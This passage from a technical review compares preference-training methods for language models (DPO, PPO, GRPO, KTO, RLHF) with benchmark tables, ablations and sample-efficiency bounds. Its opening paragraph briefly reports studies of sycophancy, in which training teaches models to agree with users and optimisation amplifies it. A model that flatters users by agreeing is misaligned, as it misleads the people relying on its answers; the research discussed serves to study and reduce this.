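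OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage didn't remove the sycophancy, but it rewarded correct answers rather than human preferences, so the result is little evidence about RLHF. A reward model trained on the same pairs would have the same best-fitting reward as DPO and could pass on the same tendency, though Blank and colleagues didn't test this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) describes a more direct route to sycophancy, in which labellers favour agreement, the reward model learns to reward it and optimisation amplifies it. Its proposed fix forbids any increase in agreement during training and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one RLHF would have produced.

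## Does DPO match reinforcement learning in direct comparisons?

DPO beat PPO in the first published tests, but the PPO runs were weak. In 2024, better-tuned PPO beat standard offline DPO, by a small margin on general benchmarks and a large one on programming. Later experiments gave DPO fresh responses during training, and in the closest comparison it roughly matched GRPO. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from offline training rather than DPO's loss.

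### The original tests

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, using GPT-2 Large. An existing sentiment classifier labelled the better response in each pair and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's own scores. Those PPO runs directly optimised the plotted reward, so their lower reward must come from poor optimisation.

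The second task used human comparisons to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without preference training, while DPO's fell much less. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on, with a win rate of 36% to PPO's 26%.

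People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference in the same comparison depended on how the prompt was worded. It preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked to consider conciseness as well as content, but only 47% of the time when asked about content alone. A lead of a few points from a single GPT-4 prompt is therefore weak evidence for either method.

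The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO model to compare with. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available one, trained on the same Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless responses, but could not get it to outperform the base Pythia 2.8B model. They compared DPO with a substitute that sampled 128 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well or better.

### PPO after better tuning

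Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, investigated why PPO did so badly in academic tests even though the developers of ChatGPT and Claude relied on it. They found that much of PPO's performance depended on normalising the advantages (how much better a response did than the value model predicted), using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy.

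The effect was large on APPS, a set of programming problems. After supervised fine-tuning, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Basic PPO cut this to 18.0%. Adding the three changes in turn raised it to 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%. A researcher who tested only the basic version would have concluded that PPO made the model worse.

With these settings, PPO did better than DPO on most measures. The table includes iterative DPO. In each round of this method, the latest model generates new responses, and a reward model or a set of program tests labels them for training.

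| Task and model | Measure | Supervised only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS competition problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts | 3.9% | Not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten programs chosen from 1,000 | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

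PPO beat DPO on dialogue by a fairly small margin. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

On safety, DPO needed much more data preparation than PPO. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced 99.5% safe responses and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset raised DPO's share to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But this last step cut the helpfulness score from 2.5 to −2.9, because the model had learned to be helpful from those pairs. Starting from the same safety-tuned model, PPO produced 99.6% safe responses and scored 4.5 for helpfulness.

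The gap was widest on programming, where the comparison was also least even. For CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, whereas PPO trained on the model's own programs. DPO then produced meaningless fragments of code, which looks more like a failed run than the best DPO can do. For APPS, iterative DPO did sample from the model, but for many problems none of the five samples was correct. The researchers then used the dataset's solution as the chosen response, so part of the training was again on text the model was unlikely to write. They also tuned PPO's settings step by step, but for DPO they mainly varied the data.

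### The same labels for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled the data more tightly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets with up to 60,908 comparisons each. They used the same comparisons for DPO and for training PPO's reward model, and PPO generated responses to the same prompts. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks, most of them scored automatically.

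PPO had a higher average than DPO with every dataset, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The two methods were almost equal on factual knowledge and following instructions. PPO's average lead is statistically significant, but it depends on how much weight each skill gets.

The overall result also hides large differences between datasets. PPO's whole lead on safety came from the data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on chatbots' responses. Training on its 2023 data reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. With the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other.

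The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in a version that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. From there, the researchers could add PPO and a larger reward model:

| Training | Average score | Gain over the row above |
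|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 | |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 4.2 |
| PPO, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 0.6 |

Llama 3 8B showed the same order, with 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO and 65.8 for PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model.

PPO can also train on extra prompts without labels, which these equal-data tests leave out. When the researchers used prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, PPO with a large reward model raised the score on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. But adding general mathematics and coding prompts to the training prompts slightly lowered the 13B model's average score and cut Llama 3 8B's from 65.8 to 58.9.

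### The same loss with old and fresh responses

DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the source by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. In the online runs, a preference model trained on the offline dataset ranked the policy's new responses. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a "gold" model stood in for people. This model had 11 billion parameters, while most of the policies had 770 million.

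Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, although the lead was small on two. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence. The design favoured offline training, since the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

They then tested several explanations. One was that online runs did better because they saw a wider range of responses, in which case an offline run on the same responses should do as well. The researchers saved everything an online run generated, shuffled it and trained a new policy on it. This barely helped, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Shuffling the responses only slightly did no harm, so training can use responses that are slightly out of date.

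Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. When the researchers trained a policy offline on responses from the finished online policy, it performed far worse than the policy that had generated them. The gap narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

The offline policies wrote worse responses even though they had learned the comparisons better. They ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly. Offline training improved when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. This suggests that a comparison is most useful when it concerns something the policy might write at that point in training. However, the models were small even for 2024, and the experiment didn't include DPO's own loss or any reinforcement learning algorithm.

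### Offline and online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They ran DPO with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one generating responses and the other learning from them. In online DPO, the generating copy receives the new weights after every training step. In semi-online DPO, it receives them every 5, 10 or 100 steps. In offline DPO, it never receives them, so all the responses come from the starting model.

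For mathematics, a program checked each answer, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, an existing reward model scored several responses, and DPO used the best and the worst. GRPO took its rewards from the same program and reward model. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

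| Test | Before training | Offline DPO | Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| AMC23 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | 32.0 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o | 27.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by an older GPT-4 | 21.3 | 38.3 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 55.0 |

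The results roughly separate the effect of fresh data from that of the loss. Moving from offline to online DPO changes only the responses, and it raised scores by 5.0 points on Math500 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Moving from online DPO to GRPO changes the loss. It lowered the Math500 score by 0.6 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.9 with the same judge, but lowered it by 5.1 with the older judge. In this study, fresh responses therefore gave consistently large gains, while the loss had a smaller effect that changed sign with the test and the judge.

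The chat figures may overstate the value of freshness. A full run had 1,500 steps of 32 prompts but only 1,000 different prompts, so it went through them 48 times. An offline run reuses its stored responses on every pass, while an online run generates new ones, so some of the gain may come from less repetition. The researchers limited this problem by keeping the best checkpoint from each run.

Online DPO also needed changes to work. Training often diverged suddenly until the researchers adjusted a setting in the optimiser. On mathematics, they replaced the reference model with newer copies of the policy during training, because responses could collapse to a very short length if it stayed fixed. The penalty therefore held the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the starting model. This means the method that matched GRPO on mathematics did not optimise exactly the same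 objective that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO.

Semi-online DPO did well here, but iterative DPO failed on programming for Xu and colleagues. Two differences between the experiments might explain this. When all the sampled answers to a prompt were wrong, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the prompt, whereas Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset. The programming problems Xu and colleagues used were also much harder for the starting model. No experiment has tested which of these differences matters.

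In another study of chat, GRPO gave the best results overall, even when DPO trained on fresh responses. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 7,500 real user prompts, using the same reward model for DPO, PPO and GRPO. Their main finding was that models chat better when they reason before answering. With GRPO, reasoning first raised the average chat score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 35.8 to 44.0, and it also helped with DPO and PPO.

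### How Ministral 3 ranks two fresh samples

The French developer Mistral used online DPO in Ministral 3, a family of open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe a procedure that repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. The current policy generates two responses.
2. A pairwise reward model reads the conversation and both responses, and estimates the probability that each is the better one.
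3. DPO updates the policy, using those probabilities instead of a simple winner and loser.

An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, while a pairwise one takes two responses together as input. The pairwise approach therefore doesn't require the assumption that every response has a hidden reward of its own. Mistral trained its pairwise model by supervised fine-tuning on judged pairs.

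If p is the probability that response A is better, and d is A's implicit reward minus B's, a loss that weights both outcomes has the form

L = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

Suppose p is 80%. The loss is lowest when σ(d) is also 80%, which means d is about 1.4. An ordinary label would keep pushing d up, however doubtful the judgement, so using probabilities reduces DPO's overfitting to single labels. This works only if the probabilities are realistic, so Mistral calibrated them by adjusting the reward model's temperature, which controls how confident its estimates are. Mistral also rescaled the loss to make it less sensitive to β.

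Fresh samples let the developers correct faults that appear during training. If a response falls into an endless loop, for example, it automatically loses.

Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO, but published no figures for this comparison. The finding agrees with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues. It does not show whether PPO or GRPO would have done better with the same pairwise reward model.

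Mistral trained the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 with GRPO and then online DPO. The GRPO training began with mathematics, code and visual problems, then moved to general requests, where a judge model marked the answers against a checklist. During online DPO, the reward model was given only the final answer, not the reasoning. This stage substantially improved the chat scores of the 8B and 14B models. The 3B model gained little on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. The gains show that online DPO can improve a model after GRPO, although the extra stage also introduced a different reward.

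### Tasks with checkable answers

Chat results don't predict results on mathematics. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama only on chat prompts, online DPO nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval 2 score but cut its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. On tasks with checkable answers, GRPO has no learned reward model to exploit, so an advantage over DPO on those tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to RLHF, which does use one.

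*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared several algorithms on GSM8K, using versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. On the 1.5B model, reinforcement learning with a form of GRPO scored 58.0% and offline DPO scored 49.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions, the simplest method, scored 54.4%. On the 0.5B model, DPO scored slightly higher than the same form of GRPO, at 34.0% against 32.5%. Li didn't run reinforcement learning on the 3B and 7B models.

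The 8.9-point lead is hard to interpret because it combines the effects of the loss and fresh responses, and some of it may reflect answer formatting. Before training, for example, the 3B model scored 62.9% when the marking program searched its text for an answer, but 10.7% when the answer had to follow the required format. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.5B models trained with five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. Two other variants of GRPO did worse than DPO on GSM8K, at 39.6% and 5.2%, though these figures come from early checkpoints.

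Li also tested 20 offline loss functions on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, running each five times. After correction for the number of comparisons, none did significantly better than ordinary DPO. This is further evidence that changing the loss alone does little to close the gap, at least for one task and one small model.

DPO has an advantage when the starting model almost never produces a good response. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight answers if they are all wrong and all score zero. If the model answers correctly 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. DPO can learn from a correct response that somebody else supplies.

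*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares nine recipes for training a model to follow a supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Starting from the same checkpoint, GRPO produced small gains, supervised fine-tuning moderate ones and DPO the largest. On questions like those in its training data, DPO came close to a perfect score with all five models tested. The paper limits its conclusion about GRPO to starting models that rarely give the answer in the supplied text.

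A smaller result in the same direction comes from *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which fine-tuned a language model to write plans for an agent. The agent's success rate was 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO. It left 166 instructions unsolved with DPO and 175 with GRPO.

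## Does KTO match DPO when both are trained?

KTO roughly matches DPO in most tests. It beat DPO by a wide margin on some tasks in its original paper, but the DPO runs there used default settings and barely improved the model. In a later study that tuned each method separately, a method closely related to KTO did slightly worse than DPO on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. KTO and DPO have also scored similarly on code, where test programs supply the labels. On mathematics, KTO did somewhat better than a DPO variant.

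### The original tests

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained on three public sets of comparisons, which they split into single labelled responses for KTO. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the ones that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets, many of them written by people, for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

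After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every model size. Without that stage, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the difference appears, but capacity can't mean size alone, since the largest Pythia model is bigger than the smallest Llama.

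The Llama result arose because DPO without supervised fine-tuning made responses much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO left the average length about the same. A judge that scores for conciseness will penalise the DPO models heavily for the extra length. Most developers do supervised fine-tuning first, so the result matters mainly to those who want to skip it.

A smaller test with human judges is better evidence for KTO. Workers at an annotation company compared responses from Mistral 7B models with the supervised targets, on 214 prompts for each method. They preferred KTO's response to the target 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 judged, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference wasn't significant.

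### The 13.5-point gain in mathematics

The best-known result in the paper comes from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from its supervised version and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table includes two variants of KTO, one that fixes the reference point at zero and one that replaces σ with log σ, the function DPO uses.

| Test | Supervised only | DPO | KTO | KTO, no reference point | KTO with log σ |
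|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 42.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.0 | 43.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 36.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

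KTO's lead over DPO is large on mathematics, reasoning and chat, and tiny on MMLU and HumanEval. On TyDi QA, KTO did worse than both DPO and the model it started from.

DPO raised the model's average over the six tests only from 35.9 to 36.1. Ivison and colleagues gained 4.2 points from DPO on UltraFeedback, though with a larger model and different tests. The comparison weakly suggests that the DPO run here was undertrained.

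When KTO uses log σ, its scores fall to almost the same level as DPO's, even though the labels are still binary. The gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from the shape of KTO's usual curve, which gives little weight to examples that seem too hard to learn, rather than from the type of label. KTO also kept most of its lead when trained on only one response from each pair, scoring 50.0 on GSM8K.

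The evidence for the reference point is weaker. Removing it lowered the GSM8K score by 4 points, but every score on that test is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that it used only 200 questions, so the drop would be eight questions. Jindal and colleagues provide better evidence with their diffusion language model, where a reference point based on the batch average raised the win rate against the original model by 5.3 to 9.3 points in three settings.

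KTO's scores also depend heavily on its other settings. Doubling the weight on desirable examples cut the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 43.0, and halving it cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. These changes are about as large as the difference between DPO and KTO, so a comparison that tries only one setting for each method can easily mislead.

### Why shared settings mislead

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depended on it more than on any other setting, and that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they give DPO's default as 5 × 10⁻⁷ and recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO. They explain that KTO's log-ratios tend to be much smaller, so training needs larger steps. The best value of β doesn't necessarily carry over from DPO either.

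Using the same learning rate for both methods may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for both in most of their own comparisons, which should have held KTO back and makes its lead more impressive. But a default isn't necessarily the best rate for a particular model and dataset, and DPO's poor result on Zephyr suggests that the default wasn't the best rate there. The paper also reports results for tuned KTO on newer models, such as 60.2% on GSM8K for Llama 3 8B, but gives no DPO results for comparison.

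### What happens with separate tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned each of eight offline methods separately in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. For most methods and models, they tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. Four of the methods, including DPO and IPO, are pairwise, meaning their losses depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each response's score up or down independently.

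KTO is not among the eight, but one of the pointwise methods, APO-Zero, is very close to it. If β times the log-ratio is a for the chosen response and b for the rejected one, APO-Zero's loss is −σ(a) + σ(b). With equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero, KTO's loss on the same two responses is 1 − σ(a) + σ(b), which differs only by a constant that has no effect on training.

| Model and test | DPO | APO-Zero |
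|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries, win rate | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, average of six mathematics tests | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, average of six mathematics tests | 32.8% | 30.8% |

The differences are small, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. The pattern across all eight methods is more convincing. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on the chat benchmarks. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so a split this clean would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B on chat and with Qwen 2.5 14B on mathematics. The two groups did about equally well on easy tasks, such as summarising Reddit posts, and with smaller models.

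Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Suppose the chosen response has a score, a, of 6 and the rejected response has a score, b, of 2. DPO gives this pair a weight of only 0.02 because the chosen response is already far ahead. APO-Zero keeps pushing the rejected response down, at 42% of full strength, because its score is still above zero. This changes the general level of scores for the prompt, although the responses were already in the right order. A small model on a hard task lacks the capacity to correct these levels, so both kinds of loss do equally well, while on an easy task the model has spare capacity. Experiments with tiny networks and an analysis of real data support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

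It's unclear how much of this applies to KTO itself. KTO's reference point can correct for a shift that affects a whole batch, but not for differences between prompts. The highest learning rate in the study was also only 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate recommended for KTO. This limit probably didn't hurt APO-Zero on chat, where it did best at the lowest rate tried, although it did so with much smaller values of β than KTO normally uses.

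Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy ones, and they offer noise as a reason for KTO's success on UltraFeedback. The results from Gorbatovski and colleagues count against this prediction, because DPO did slightly better than the method most similar to KTO on the same dataset.

### Mathematics with right and wrong answers

If a program can check an answer, each response automatically gets the binary label that KTO needs.

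*Step-KTO*, by Lin and colleagues, compares KTO with iterative reasoning preference optimisation (IRPO), which combines DPO's loss with a supervised loss on the chosen responses. In each round, the latest model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers balanced the correct and incorrect solutions so that both methods trained on the same number of examples. The Step-KTO method also uses a label for each reasoning step, supplied by Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows accuracy on Math500 for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 53.4% before the first round.

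| Round | IRPO | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 60.6% | 63.2% |

KTO finished 5.2 points ahead of IRPO, which had led after the first round but then got worse. Stopping IRPO at its best round would have cut the gap to 2.4 points, or 12 questions out of 500. The methods were closer on larger models after a single round. With Llama 3.1 70B, KTO scored 75.6% and IRPO 74.4%, and with Llama 3.3 70B, both scored 78.6%.

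All the methods used the same β and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is twice DPO's usual default and a fifth of KTO's. IRPO might therefore have declined because its steps were too large. The experiment didn't include a search over learning rates, so it can't distinguish this explanation from a real advantage for KTO.

Step-KTO, which adds labels for individual steps, had a final score 2.6 points higher than KTO's and slightly reduced bad reasoning. At the start, a separate model found a faulty step in 27.3% of solutions with correct final answers. This fell to 21.1% after KTO and 19.9% after Step-KTO.

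### Code that passes or fails its tests

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same idea to programming. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers kept at most one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. DPO could train only on problems with both, while KTO could also use problems with only one.

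They then labelled each function within each program by running automatically generated tests on it, and trained a function-level version of KTO on both kinds of label. The table shows the share of problems solved in the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks.

| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO | Function-level KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
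| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 10.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.8% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% | 16.2% |

The test has 148 problems, so KTO never beat DPO by more than one problem. Across all four models and seven benchmarks, KTO scored higher than DPO in 12 cases, lower in 8 and the same in 8. KTO's learning rate was twice DPO's and at the bottom of the range recommended for KTO, but the researchers don't report searching for the best rate for either method. They repeated the KTO training with different random seeds but did not repeat the DPO training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, the 3B model averaged 10.9% over three KTO runs and scored 11.2% in the single DPO run.

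The extra labels helped more reliably than the switch from DPO to KTO. In every repeated run, function-level KTO beat ordinary KTO on both benchmarks. Much of the benefit came from programs where the two kinds of label disagreed, such as a program that passed its tests although one of its functions failed its own tests. When the researchers left out the function labels that conflicted with the overall result, the 3B model's score on the hard problems fell to 11.5%, the same as with ordinary KTO.

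Label quality also mattered. When the researchers replaced the test results for individual functions with judgements from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, the models trained on those labels did worse, especially on the harder benchmarks. Its judgements matched the test results for 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed.

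## Does DPO save human labels, or computing?

DPO saves computing but doesn't by itself save labels, because it learns from the same comparisons that RLHF uses to train a reward model. It may need more labels than RLHF, since a trained reward model can score any number of new responses, while offline DPO learns only from pairs that somebody has already judged.

### The same comparisons for both methods

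Rafailov and colleagues define the reward model's loss and the DPO loss as averages over the same dataset, so 20,000 comparisons require 20,000 judgements either way. They suggest reusing public datasets instead of collecting new judgements. If the model that wrote the responses isn't available, they first fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference model, which brings the reference model closer to the data. Reusing a public dataset saves labels, but it could save them for RLHF too, because the same dataset could train a reward model.

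### How a reward model stretches the labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 human comparisons and 50,000 unlabelled prompts. Offline DPO can train only on the comparisons. A reward model trained on the same comparisons can score four responses to each unlabelled prompt, 200,000 in total, without more human work. These scores extend the human preferences to responses the policy is currently generating, though they can be wrong.

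Singhal, Lambert and colleagues tested this on four artificial tasks in *D2PO* (2024). A known scoring rule replaced human labellers and supplied 50,000 comparisons per task. Plain DPO trained on these comparisons directly. Two other methods used them to train a reward model, which then rated new responses for training with either PPO or DPO's loss. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

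| Task | DPO on the labels alone | Reward model, then PPO | Reward model, then DPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 12.0 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Use words from a list | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Write text that is more probable under a larger model than a smaller one | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Work through arithmetic | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

Adding a reward model to DPO's loss improved the result on all four tasks, with no extra labels. PPO with a reward model beat plain DPO on only two of them, so a reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. The models were very small, with 125 million parameters on three tasks and 1.3 billion on arithmetic.

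As the policy moved away from the responses that the reward model was trained on, the reward model's accuracy sometimes fell to about 50%, which is chance. D2PO therefore reserves some of its labels for new responses and uses them to update the reward model during training. On the word-list task, it needed 100 new labels to reach a score that online DPO without a reward model reached with 300. On arithmetic, it did not clearly need fewer labels. On general chat, it earned higher rewards with a small number of labels, but its AlpacaEval 2 results were not consistently better.

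A larger experiment at Google DeepMind found a much bigger saving. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with several forms of RLHF. The simplest form used only comparisons between responses from the starting model. The most efficient form updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the result that the simplest form reached with 200,000.

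Part of this gain came from choosing which pairs to label. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each possible pair would win. The labeller then saw the pair on which those predictions varied most. If a prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment, for example, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is more informative than one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

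Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than the simplest form of RLHF, but was not competitive with online RLHF with a reward model. They don't specify the loss they used, so this is only indirect evidence about online DPO. The labels came from a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The simulator followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and also judged the final policies. Real labellers would fit that model less closely, and a method that needs their answers after every 64 comparisons would be harder to run. The paper's projected 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves.

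### A case where DPO needs more comparisons

Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more comparisons than a reward model even when both networks can represent the right answer. In their proof, each token has d numerical features, of which only k affect its own reward. The policy writes two tokens, and the best choice for the first also depends on the reward expected from the second, which in this task depends on all d features. For the first token, a reward model therefore has to learn only k important weights, while DPO has to learn d.

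With n comparisons, the two errors have these bounds:

DPO: at least of order d / n

Reward learning: at most of order √(k log d / n)

Both bounds use the same error measure, which is the squared difference between each pair's estimated and true reward gaps, averaged over all pairs in the training data. The bounds can therefore be compared, but they leave out constant factors, so the figures below show how the errors scale, not their actual size. The figures use d = 1,000 and k = 10. The last column uses a faster rate, k log d / n, which Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* under an extra condition on the features in the data.

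| Comparisons | DPO, at least | Reward learning, at most | Reward learning under the extra condition, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.0007 |

If the constants are similar, DPO's lowest possible error at 2,000 comparisons is above reward learning's highest. At 100,000 comparisons, DPO's minimum is 0.010 and reward learning's maximum is 0.026, so either method could be more accurate. If the extra condition holds, reward learning keeps a 14-fold advantage at every sample size, and the bounds cross at about 14,500 comparisons only because one of them is loose.

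The advantage may vanish for other reasons:

- The reward may depend on most of the features, which leaves little for the reward model to exploit.
- The reward model needs a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The standard reward-model loss has no such penalty, and without it the guarantee is only of order d/n, the same as DPO's minimum.
- If a response is a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens, and both methods use the same features, they have the same weights to learn and need equally many comparisons.

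A more accurate reward also doesn't translate directly into a better policy. Shi and colleagues' bound on how far the RLHF policy falls short shrinks only with the fourth root of k log d / n. At 2,000 comparisons, this root is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the corresponding term in DPO's bound. Each bound multiplies its term by a factor that depends on the data.

They also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons about safety and general quality. Explicit reward learning did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This result agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that a sparse reward was the cause. Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward depends on exact wording, which could produce a similar gap.

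Without sparsity, either method can have the smaller error bound, depending on the number of comparisons. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far each method's average reward falls short of the best possible. If the reward and the policy each have d features and there are n comparisons, the bound is of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO, apart from an error that both methods share. With d at 1,000 and β at 0.1, the two are equal at 100,000 comparisons. RLHF has the smaller bound with fewer comparisons, and DPO with more. If the policy needs more features than the reward, the comparison becomes more favourable to RLHF.

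### Memory

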